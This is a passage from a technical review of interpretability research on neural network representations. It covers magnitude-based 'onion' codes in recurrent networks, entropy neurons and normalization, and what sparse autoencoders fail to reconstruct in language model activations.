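- Scale as an address means that size determines which item a vector refers to. For example, a long vector might mean that the first word was "dog", and a shorter vector in the same direction that the second word was "dog".

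If a network uses scale as an address, making a vector longer changes what it means.

### Two signs on one line

Suppose a network has to store two signs, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each +1 or −1, in a single number:

$$x = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2.$$

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |

A threshold at zero gives $s_1$. But $s_2$ alternates between $-1$ and $+1$ as $x$ increases, so any single threshold gets at least one of the four cases wrong. Recovering $s_2$ takes three steps: finding $s_1$, subtracting it from $x$, and multiplying the remainder by ten. For $x = -0.9$, this gives $s_1 = -1$, a remainder of $0.1$, and $s_2 = +1$.

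This code still adds its items together, but it breaks the scaling condition because multiplying the contribution of $s_2$ by ten turns it into a contribution of $s_1$. An SAE could reconstruct these numbers perfectly with one atom for positive values and one for negative values, each with an activity of 1.1 or 0.9. But a researcher who interpreted the activity as an intensity would see two slightly different amounts of one property and miss $s_2$.

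The code also needs precision. It could store a third sign at a scale of 0.01 and a fourth at 0.001, but each sign tolerates only a tenth as much noise as the one before.

### Onion representations in recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found that small networks can learn a code of this kind. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything they remember in one vector, the hidden state. In the type they used, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the hidden state changes at each step according to

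$$\mathbf{h}_t = (1-\mathbf{z}_t)\odot\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{z}_t\odot\mathbf{u}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $\mathbf{z}_t$ lie between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old entry, and a gate near 1 replaces it.

The task was to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. While repeating, the network received its own previous output as input at each step. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries on a million sequences, with five runs per size. They then tested three hypotheses about the hidden state at the moment when the network has read the whole sequence:

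1. Each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace.
2. Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own linear subspace.
3. All positions share the same directions, and scale says which position a token belongs to.

For the two linear hypotheses, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position or pair. They then copied some of these coordinates from one sequence's hidden state into another's, and checked whether the network produced the matching mixture of the two sequences. To test the scale hypothesis, they replaced token $a$ with token $b$ at position $j$ by changing the hidden state to

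$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{s}_j\odot(\mathbf{e}_b-\mathbf{e}_a), \qquad \mathbf{s}_j = \mathbf{g}\,\boldsymbol{\gamma}^{\,j} + \boldsymbol{\beta}j + \mathbf{c}.$$

They learned one vector $\mathbf{e}$ for each token, and the numbers that set the scale $\mathbf{s}_j$ were the same for all tokens. The table gives average accuracies:

| Size of hidden state | Repeats the sequence | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
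|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At the two smallest sizes, only the scale intervention works. When Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so the scale could no longer adapt to the position, accuracy fell to 21%. They call the code an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

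The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position, as the linear picture predicts. But the scale intervention also works on them, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. It works partly because $\mathbf{s}_j$ holds a separate scale for every entry of the hidden state. If the entries shrink at different rates, a token's vector changes direction as well as length between positions, and the intervention can reproduce a linear code.

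The case for onions in the small networks therefore also depends on other evidence, including the failure of both linear interventions and the behavior of the gates. In a 1,024-entry network, the gates close sharply at different times, which freezes different entries at different positions. In a 64-entry network, they all close gradually together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale than the one before.

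Probes give the clearest evidence. In the 64-entry networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence only 1% of the time, and a small non-linear network did so 4% of the time. A probe that repeatedly picked out the strongest token and subtracted it at the right scale recovered the whole sequence 97% of the time.

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version of the code, in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. With $\mathbf{a} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (0, 1)$, the sequence b, a, b becomes

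$$(0, 1) + 0.4\,(1, 0) + 0.16\,(0, 1) = (0.4,\ 1.16).$$

The larger coordinate belongs to b, so the network outputs b and subtracts it, which leaves (0.4, 0.16). Now a is larger, so the network outputs a and subtracts 0.4, which leaves (0, 0.16), and the next output is b again. This works for long sequences because the sum 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ... stays below 0.67, so the later tokens together never add up to more than the current one. All five training runs of the toy model reached perfect accuracy.

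With 30 symbols in nine positions, a code that gives each combination its own direction needs 270 directions, while an onion needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues see this as the reason that only small networks use onions. But they also trained GRUs with 64 entries that didn't receive their own output while repeating. These networks still solved the task, and the linear intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time. A linear code therefore fits into 64 dimensions, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Networks seem to learn the onion when they are small and feedback makes peeling easy.

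The result is a clear counterexample to the claim that neural networks represent everything as directions. It doesn't show that magnitude-based codes are common, and even on this task, linear codes replaced them as the networks grew.

### Normalization and vector length

Transformers handle magnitude differently from these GRUs because they contain normalization layers. LayerNorm, the usual kind, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction. In GPT-2, every attention and MLP layer receives a normalized copy of the residual stream, and so does the final step that computes the logits. Doubling the whole activation therefore barely changes the next layer's input.

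Length still matters because each layer adds its output to the unnormalized residual stream. The longer the residual stream vector already is, the less later layers can change its direction. An output of length 1 can turn a vector of length 5 by about 11°, but a vector of length 50 by only about 1°.

Normalization can also turn length into direction. Suppose an activation has a fixed component of 10 and a perpendicular component that is either 5 or 20. Its length is then 11.2 or 22.4. Scaling it to length 1 gives

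$$(10,\ 5) \to (0.89,\ 0.45), \qquad (10,\ 20) \to (0.45,\ 0.89).$$

The fixed component was the same in both cases before normalization, but afterward it is 0.89 for the vector of length 5 and 0.45 for the vector of length 20. A linear probe along that direction can therefore recover the original length. Without the fixed component, normalization would have given both vectors length 1 and erased the difference.

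### Entropy neurons

Some language models use this effect to regulate their confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last MLP layer, known as entropy neurons. These neurons have large output weights, which training normally discourages unless they are useful. Yet they have almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write into directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

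In the example above, suppose the component of 10 determines the logits and an entropy neuron controls the component of 5. Raising that second component from 5 to 20 adds nothing to any logit directly, but it doubles the number that the final normalization divides by, so every logit is halved. If the logits of the top two tokens were 4 apart, they are now 2 apart. The top token stays the same, but if those two tokens were the only options, its probability would fall from 98% to 88%.

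To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor held constant. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, holding the divisor constant removed most of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in larger models, up to Llama 2 7B.

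GPT-2 Small becomes very confident in its predictions when a sequence of 100 tokens is repeated. When Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong.

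Entropy neurons are compatible with linear storage, because each one writes along a fixed direction with some intensity. The non-linear part is LayerNorm's division, which an analysis will miss if it treats the divisor as a constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in a common method for estimating each attention head's direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were off by about half of the true effect on average.

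Baroni and colleagues also replaced the normalization layers of GPT-2 models, one at a time, with versions that divide by a constant, and fine-tuned the models as they went. On held-out text from the fine-tuning source, the loss ended up only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their normalization. The entropy neurons became inactive, so GPT-2 can manage nearly as well without this mechanism. The original models may still have used length, since the fine-tuning pushed the vectors at different tokens towards similar lengths and the models could adapt. One hint that they did is that the largest model without normalization became wildly overconfident on a few unusual sequences, which is the kind of mistake that entropy neurons limit.

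### Vector length and concepts in language models

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether vector length carries information about the content of the text, as distinct from the model's confidence in its output. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the full activations, activations scaled to length 1, or the length alone. Removing the length made almost no difference, and probes given only the length did little better than chance.

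This is good evidence for those concepts, but each has two opposite poles. A linear probe on length alone can only find a property that rises or falls with length, so it would miss a concept that occurred at medium lengths.

Length did affect how well steering worked. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations towards a concept until their cosine similarity with its direction was 0.7. Making the turned vectors 20% longer than the originals gave more fluent text than keeping the original length, with little change in how strongly the concept appeared. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information. But lengthening a vector doesn't change the proportions of its components, and the next normalization layer removes the extra length. A more likely explanation is that steering disturbs the computations of later layers, and the extra length reduces those layers' influence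 on the direction of the residual stream.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared how much a model's loss rises when its activations change direction and when they change length. They rotated or rescaled the middle-layer activations of Pythia-410M, a small open model, moving each activation the same distance either way. Activations typically had lengths of 15 to 25. Moving them a distance of 1 raised the loss by 0.368 by rotation, but by only 0.009 by rescaling.

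The result was reversed for grammar. The model originally preferred the correct verb form ("the dogs run") in 89.5% of sentence pairs. After a move of 5, this fell to 69.1% with rescaling and 87.9% with rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and magnitude have partly distinct roles, and that magnitude matters more for fine grammatical judgments.

That conclusion seems too strong. Rescaling an activation also changes the balance between the contributions of earlier and later layers, which could hurt the model even if length carried no information about grammar. The grammar scores are strange too, because the rotation that barely affected them raised the loss from 4.1 to about 7.9, which ruins the model's predictions of ordinary text. And Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with RMSNorm, the variant of layer normalization that Llama models use.

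### Scale as an address in transformers

None of these results shows a transformer using a vector's magnitude to encode which item the vector refers to. Lee and colleagues list the onion code only for GRUs in their table of evidence for and against linear representations.

Such a code is compatible with normalization, which divides the whole vector by one number, so tokens stored at scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16 keep those proportions. It can also work at limited precision, at least for short sequences. Csordás and colleagues found that their GRUs learned onion representations easily even with 16-bit numbers. They suspect that transformers could learn them too, because large language models also have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions.

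Onions may also be rare. Csordás and colleagues point out that an onion suits only tasks that need the items in order or in reverse order, because a reader has to peel off the outer layers first. A transformer also usually doesn't need to pack a sequence into one vector, since attention can access the earlier tokens directly.

When a transformer needs to store an ordered pair in one vector, it could do so by direction. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes a scheme that stores the pair $(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y})$ as $A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$, where $A$ and $B$ are different matrices. If they are random rotations, the features of $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ point in nearly perpendicular directions, and dot products can read each item separately. The toy onion is the special case where the matrices only scale their input, by factors of 1 and 0.4, and dot products can't separate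 the items. Attention layers already apply learned matrices to the vectors they copy, so they could easily produce the version that linear probes can read.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that single neurons in Llama and GPT-2 often respond to several concepts, which tend to occupy different ranges of the neuron's activity. This could mean that the size of the activation identifies the concept, but ordinary superposition could also produce the pattern. If a neuron responds to one direction, and two features of equal intensity lie at 30° and 60° to it, they will activate the neuron at 0.87 and 0.5 times that intensity. The concepts then have separate ranges even though each one is a direction. To show that the size of the activation identifies the concept, an experimenter would have to change only that size and find that later layers switch from one concept to the other instead of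 responding more or less strongly to the same one.

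## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

Researchers can test for an onion code or a helix only if they already suspect it is there. The remainder (the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction) contains everything an SAE misses, including structure that nobody has thought of. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared length of the remainder divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the mean activation has an FVU of 1.

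### A constant in the scaling law

Larger dictionaries have a lower FVU, but each increase in size helps less than the one before. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 Small and on models from the family of OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest had 16 million atoms. For SAEs with $n$ atoms, of which $k$ are active at a time, they fitted a formula to the share of variance missed in the GPT-4 family. With rounded numbers, it is

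$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the right-hand term doesn't depend on $n$ at all. The formula gives these values:

| Atoms in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active atoms, an SAE needs a dictionary about 70 times as large to halve the part of the unexplained variance that shrinks with dictionary size. It would still miss the 20% of the variance that does not depend on dictionary size.

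Gao and colleagues hadn't expected their formula to need a constant, but including one made it fit much better. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or some noise. But the constant can't be the limit of the error for an unlimited dictionary. They point out that an infinitely large SAE could have an atom in the direction of every possible activation, so it would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active atom and explain nothing. The constant describes the error at sizes that people can train, and over that range a very slow decline can look like a constant.

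Newer dictionaries, including those that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, still leave a sizeable part of the activations unexplained. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a 50,000-atom SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B that explained 86.4% of the variance with 1,024 atoms active at a time.

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer of each model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The error was highest in the middle layers, and adding atoms reduced it much more at some layers than at others. But Gemma Scope has only two dictionary sizes for most layers, and two points can't show whether the error is falling slowly towards zero or towards a constant. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the constant at only six layers, three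 in each model. It was larger where the activations were more curved and had more local dimensions. They call this suggestive, which seems right, since randomly ordering the three layers in each model would match the prediction in both models one time in 36.

They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature explained only 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size, 4,096 atoms, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for the number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

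Curvature can leave an error that extra atoms hardly reduce, though this result depends partly on the number of active atoms. The SAEs had 32 active atoms, which is more than enough for a flat manifold with at most 16 dimensions. But a curved manifold can bend into more dimensions than 32 atoms can span, and the SAE then has to approximate it piece by piece.

### Predicting the remainder from the activation

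The size of the remainder doesn't show what is in it, but testing whether a linear regression can predict it from the activation can help. Suppose activations are sums of three perpendicular features, and the SAE has atoms for only two of them. The remainder is then $\mathbf{d}_3(\mathbf{d}_3\cdot\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{d}_3$ is the third feature's unit direction and $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. This is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$, so a linear regression could predict it perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has the third atom as well but ignores intensities below 0.5. The remainder has length 0.3 at an intensity of 0.3 but is zero at an intensity of 2, so it can't be a linear function of the activation.

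Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to split the remainders of 329 SAEs. (Joshua Engels also led the study of weekday circles.) The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they did the following:

1. Record about 247,000 activations $\mathbf{x}$ and their remainders $\mathbf{e}$. Leave out the first 200 tokens of every text, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct.
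2. Use 150,000 of these to fit a matrix $B$ that makes $B\mathbf{x}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{e}$, and test it on the rest.
3. Call $B\mathbf{x}$ the linear part of the remainder and $\mathbf{e} - B\mathbf{x}$ the nonlinear part.
4. Fit a vector $\mathbf{a}$ so that $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ predicts the squared length of the remainder.

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance of the remainder, depending on the SAE, and for less in SAEs with more atoms or more active atoms. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone does not explain the linear part. If it did, the linear part would be a small copy of the activation and have a cosine similarity of 1 with it, but the measured similarity was only about 0.5.

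In middle layers, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly the same. For example, suppose a small SAE misses 30% of the variance and the regression predicts half of that. The nonlinear part is then 15% of the variance. If a larger SAE misses 22% and the regression predicts 32% of that, the nonlinear part is still $0.22 \times 0.68 \approx 15\%$.

Engels and colleagues found this pattern at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with a similar L0. It also held for individual tokens. At the four other layers they examined in detail, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. The nonlinear part also shrank as L0 rose. The pattern therefore isn't general, and we don't know whether it continues beyond the dictionary sizes they tested.

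The squared length of the remainder was much easier to predict than its direction, with an $R^2$ of 70–95% for most SAEs, though the prediction was worse in the first few layers and the last few. A linear function can predict squared length exactly if the features are perpendicular and each is always either absent or at a fixed intensity. In the earlier example, where the intensities are 3 and 2, the vector $\mathbf{a} = 3\mathbf{d}_1 + 2\mathbf{d}_2$ gives $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} = 9$ when only the first feature is active, 4 when only the second is, and $9 + 4 = 13$ when both are, which matches the squared length each time. If the intensities vary, the prediction is only approximate.

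Predicting the length of an SAE's error on a token tells us how badly the SAE will do, but not what it will miss. The same tokens are hard for SAEs of different sizes. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicted a large SAE's squared error well, so a larger dictionary mostly shrinks the same errors.

### Are the two parts different in kind?

Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part consists mainly of features the SAE hasn't learned yet, possibly along with noise or other dense structure. They think the nonlinear part consists mainly of errors the SAE makes when reconstructing features it has learned.

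They checked whether their method could separate these sources by using SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, since reconstructions are exact sums of known atoms. They deleted some atoms to imitate unlearned features, then added random noise to either the artificial activations or the SAE's output. Noise in the activations correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure in the linear part, and at only 0.14 with their estimate of introduced errors. Noise in the output correlated at 0.90 with the estimate of introduced errors and at 0.10 with the estimate of dense structure.

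The method didn't work on artificial activations built from random vectors, where the size of the nonlinear part changed with the number of missing features even when Engels and colleagues added no noise. Their interpretation therefore depends on real networks' features being arranged more like SAE atoms than like random vectors.

Several further tests compared the two parts directly:

- The squared length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains less that resembles a sparse sum of features.
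- For one SAE whose remainder was about half linear and half nonlinear, they trained a new SAE on each half. The new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part.
- The atoms learned from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Engels and colleagues measured this by having a language model describe each atom and then use the description to predict which texts activate it.
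- Adding either part back to the SAE's reconstruction repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

These differences are all in the same direction, but the gaps between the new SAEs are small. If the linear part were mostly unlearned features, we might expect a new SAE to miss much less than 54% of it. The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions, so we can't dismiss it as harmless.

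If the SAE's encoder causes the nonlinear part by choosing the wrong atoms or the wrong activities, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping each dictionary fixed and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks atoms one by one for each activation. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This is evidence that the encoder isn't the main cause. The atoms could still be wrong, or the SAE might need more of them to be active.

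They also tried to predict the remainder at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAEs trained on the components that feed into it. Each of these SAEs predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear part and 6–10% of the whole remainder. Most of what the SAE missed at layer 20 was therefore not a linear function of what the earlier SAEs had found.

Claflin explains the remainder differently, proposing that networks encode how features combine as well as which features are present. "Surprise" combined with "birthday" means something different from "surprise" combined with "diagnosis", and a plain sum of atoms might miss this. To test the idea, he took the 250 most active atoms for each activation and trained a second model to predict the remainder from them, using each atom's activity and the products of pairs of activities. This model reduced the reconstruction error by 23%.

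However, 95.5% of the correction came from the terms that treat each atom separately. Adding such terms is the same as changing the atoms. If the correction is $C\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{f}$ holds the activities and $C$ is a matrix, then

$$W_d\,\mathbf{f} + C\,\mathbf{f} = (W_d + C)\,\mathbf{f}.$$

The result is an ordinary SAE decoder with slightly different atoms. There was probably room for improvement because Claflin had trained the SAE to use 1,024 atoms at a time, not 250. Only the other 4.5% is evidence about combinations. He did find that changing one of the combination features had a non-additive effect on formal and emotional words, so some such structure may exist. But it explains very little of this remainder.

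### How much the remainder matters to the model

FVU weights all errors of the same length equally, but a model's output may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. A more direct test is to replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

How good an SAE's reconstructions seem depends on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions from their largest SAE into GPT-4, the reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the activations does enormous damage. If it raised the loss by 10, for example, an SAE that recovered 98.2% would still raise it by 0.18, which is a lot for a language model. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 with the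 reconstructions inserted. They found it would take 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4.

The choice of comparison also matters for a finding by Wes Gurnee in 2024. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) describes how Gurnee replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. He then replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the originals as the reconstructions. The reconstructions changed the probabilities far more. Claflin puts the factor at 2 to 4.5 and found a factor of 3 in OpenLLaMA-3B. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological, and they seemed unusually harmful for their size.

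Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because GPT-2 Small's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, so on average only 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length falls within the 50 directions where activations vary most. If later layers respond mainly to those directions, most of the random error has little effect.

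Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, confirmed that GPT-2 Small is much less sensitive to evenly spread random directions than to random directions that vary in the same pattern as real activations. They didn't test SAE errors. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus, where a change barely affects the output until it reaches a certain size.

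Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in the earlier study's directions, which ran from the original activation towards another one. Moving a tenth of the way from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{y}$ gives $0.9\,\mathbf{x} + 0.1\,\mathbf{y}$, so it also erases a tenth of the original, and erasing is especially disruptive. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations. If the linear picture is right, this difference is a mixture of feature directions, some with a minus sign, and has no special connection to the original activation.

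This baseline closed most of the gap Gurnee found. At layer 6, SAE errors and the new random errors changed the predictions by nearly the same amount. At other layers the two were generally closer than before, but how close varied widely, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain the variation. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the effect "disappears" with a better baseline.

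SAE errors still do damage, but the new result means that they do about as much as a random mixture of real features of the same length. This fits the finding that much of the error is a linear function of the activation, since such an error would tend to lie in directions where activations vary. Claflin used only the evenly spread baseline, so his factor of 3 isn't evidence that the errors are unusually harmful.

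Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as, or instead of, its activations. These SAEs tend to leave more of the activations unexplained than ordinary SAEs do, but they change the model's predictions less. When activations were moved in the direction of these SAEs' errors, the output hardly changed until the distance reached about 50, and then it changed quickly. A low FVU is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving the model's behavior.

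Even a vector made entirely of SAE atoms can behave differently from a real activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports weaker plateaus around these synthetic vectors than around real activations. Choosing atoms with realistic sparsity and angles between them made the synthetic vectors behave more like real activations. How atoms occur together seems to matter, and a list of atoms doesn't include that information.

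### Error nodes in circuits

The remainder is also a problem for researchers who use SAEs to trace how a model produces an answer. To study how a model continues "The girls that the assistants hate" with a plural verb, for example, a researcher can draw a graph, or circuit, whose nodes are SAE atoms at different layers and tokens and whose edges show how strongly one atom affects another. Because the atoms don't add up to the full activations, the graph also needs a node for the remainder, called an error node, at each layer and token. Error nodes make the graph match the original model exactly, but nobody can say what they represent.

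Error nodes can be among the most important nodes in a graph. Samuel Marks and colleagues, who developed circuits of SAE atoms, found that deleting the residual stream's error nodes badly disrupted their circuits, while deleting those of the attention and MLP layers did less harm.

This could happen because the error nodes carry information that later layers need. But they might only keep the activation within the range that later layers normally receive. Without them, the activation is an unusual vector, and the model may process it badly even if all the relevant information is still there.

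Copying error nodes from one prompt to another can help distinguish these explanations. In Gemma 2 2B, copying them from a prompt with the opposite kind of subject makes the opposite verb form more likely. If error nodes only kept activations within their normal range, copying them would not favour a particular verb form, so they seem to carry some information about the prompt.

It isn't clear which part of the remainder carries this information. Repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts separately would help to identify it. If the linear part carries it, a likely candidate is a variable that needs several dimensions but has short vectors. An SAE would have to use several atoms to represent such a variable, which would reduce its error only slightly, even if later layers depended on the variable.

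### How the wrong L0 distorts atoms

An SAE that can't use enough atoms at once can reduce its error by learning the wrong ones, so a smaller remainder doesn't always mean a better dictionary.

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have an intensity of 1 when active. A third of the inputs contain only A, a third only B, and a third both, so the activations are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The correct dictionary has the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the SAE can use only one atom at a time, this dictionary reconstructs single-feature inputs perfectly but has a squared error of 1 when both features are active.

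The SAE can do better by keeping A's atom and tilting B's atom 32° towards it, to $(0.53, 0.85)$. It then uses the tilted atom both for B alone and for A and B together, with a small error each time. The average squared errors are:

| Dictionary | One active atom allowed | Two active atoms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct atoms | 0.33 | 0 |
| B's atom tilted towards A | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With one active atom, training favours the wrong dictionary because its error is less than half that of the correct one, but with two active atoms, training favours the correct dictionary. A researcher who allowed only one active atom and chose the dictionary with the smallest error would therefore choose the one with the tilted atom, which responds most strongly when A and B occur together.

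An L0 that is too high causes a different problem, because many combinations of atoms can then rebuild the same activation and sparsity does little to select the right one. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 Small. As they raised the number of active atoms, the atoms at first matched known properties such as sentiment or language better, but the match got worse again with 512 active atoms in a 768-dimensional space.

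Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. It may also differ between tokens, while a TopK SAE uses the same L0 for all of them. A wrong L0 might explain why the nonlinear part stayed constant as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with an L0 of about 60. If many tokens have more active features than that, the atoms could be distorted at every dictionary size, and a better encoder for the same atoms wouldn't help. The nonlinear part was smaller at a higher L0, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

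Choosing the right L0 may not be enough when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* describes what can happen to hierarchical features such as "math" and "algebra". Suppose every text about algebra activates both features with an intensity of 1. The correct dictionary represents such a text with two active atoms, for a total activity of 2. An SAE can instead learn an algebra atom that points halfway between the two directions. The math atom then stays off, and the algebra atom represents the text with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

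Someone inspecting the math atom would find that it responds to many mathematical texts but misses algebra for no apparent reason. *A is for Absorption* reports such gaps in hundreds of SAEs for language models, and its results suggest that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity isn't enough to remove them. In this case both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so the remainder doesn't reveal the gap.

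## Noise or unfound structure in a deterministic network

It is tempting to call whatever an SAE misses noise. But a trained network doesn't normally use random numbers to compute an activation. Its weights and the input fix every activation, apart from tiny rounding errors, so calling part of an activation noise needs some explanation. The word could mean at least five things here:

- rounding error
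- interference, the error that other active features cause when a later layer or a probe reads one feature
- variation that later layers ignore
- traces of the random starting weights, or of accidents in training, that serve no function
- misfit, or whatever a chosen model of the activations fails to reproduce

Running the network again with more precise numbers is an easy way to test for rounding error, which should be small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%. A hundred independent roundings would add at most about 0.15% to the unexplained share of an activation's squared length, while SAEs often miss 10% or more. Later layers could amplify these errors, so the test is still worth running. But a small value isn't necessarily rounding error, since the onion codes in recurrent networks store real information at small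 scales.

To test whether later layers ignore some variation, an experimenter can swap that part of the activation between inputs and see whether the output changes. The result can depend on which output is measured. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found SAE atoms in Gemma 2 2B that read largely from directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Removing one pair of these atoms still lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and freezing the normalization layer's scaling made this effect much smaller. A test of direct effects on the logits would have missed it. Average loss can also be misleading, because it barely changes when a variable matters only once in a million tokens.

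One way to test for traces of initialization is to train several networks from different starting weights and compare them, but different activations don't imply different features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pairs of systems that store identical features along different random directions. With ten times as many features as dimensions, a standard similarity score is about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations restored the similarity. A better test would recover the features first, look for any that appear in only one network, and check whether removing those changes that network's output.

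Untrained networks are also a useful control. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which probes on a randomly initialized chess model scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights. The model had not been trained, but castling rights correlate with the move number and the format of the game record.

Misfit depends on the model being fitted. A straight line fitted to a wave leaves a large error, but a fitted wave does not. The SAE remainder is noise in this sense by definition, and the way to test whether it contains structure is to fit another kind of model.

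### Interference among 64 features

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and represents each feature with a random vector of length 1. On some input, 64 features are active, each with an intensity of 1. A probe reads a feature by taking the dot product of the feature's vector with the activation. The correct reading for an inactive feature is 0.

The dot product of two random directions is 0 on average, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. The probe picks up 64 of these small overlaps with random signs, so the typical reading error is

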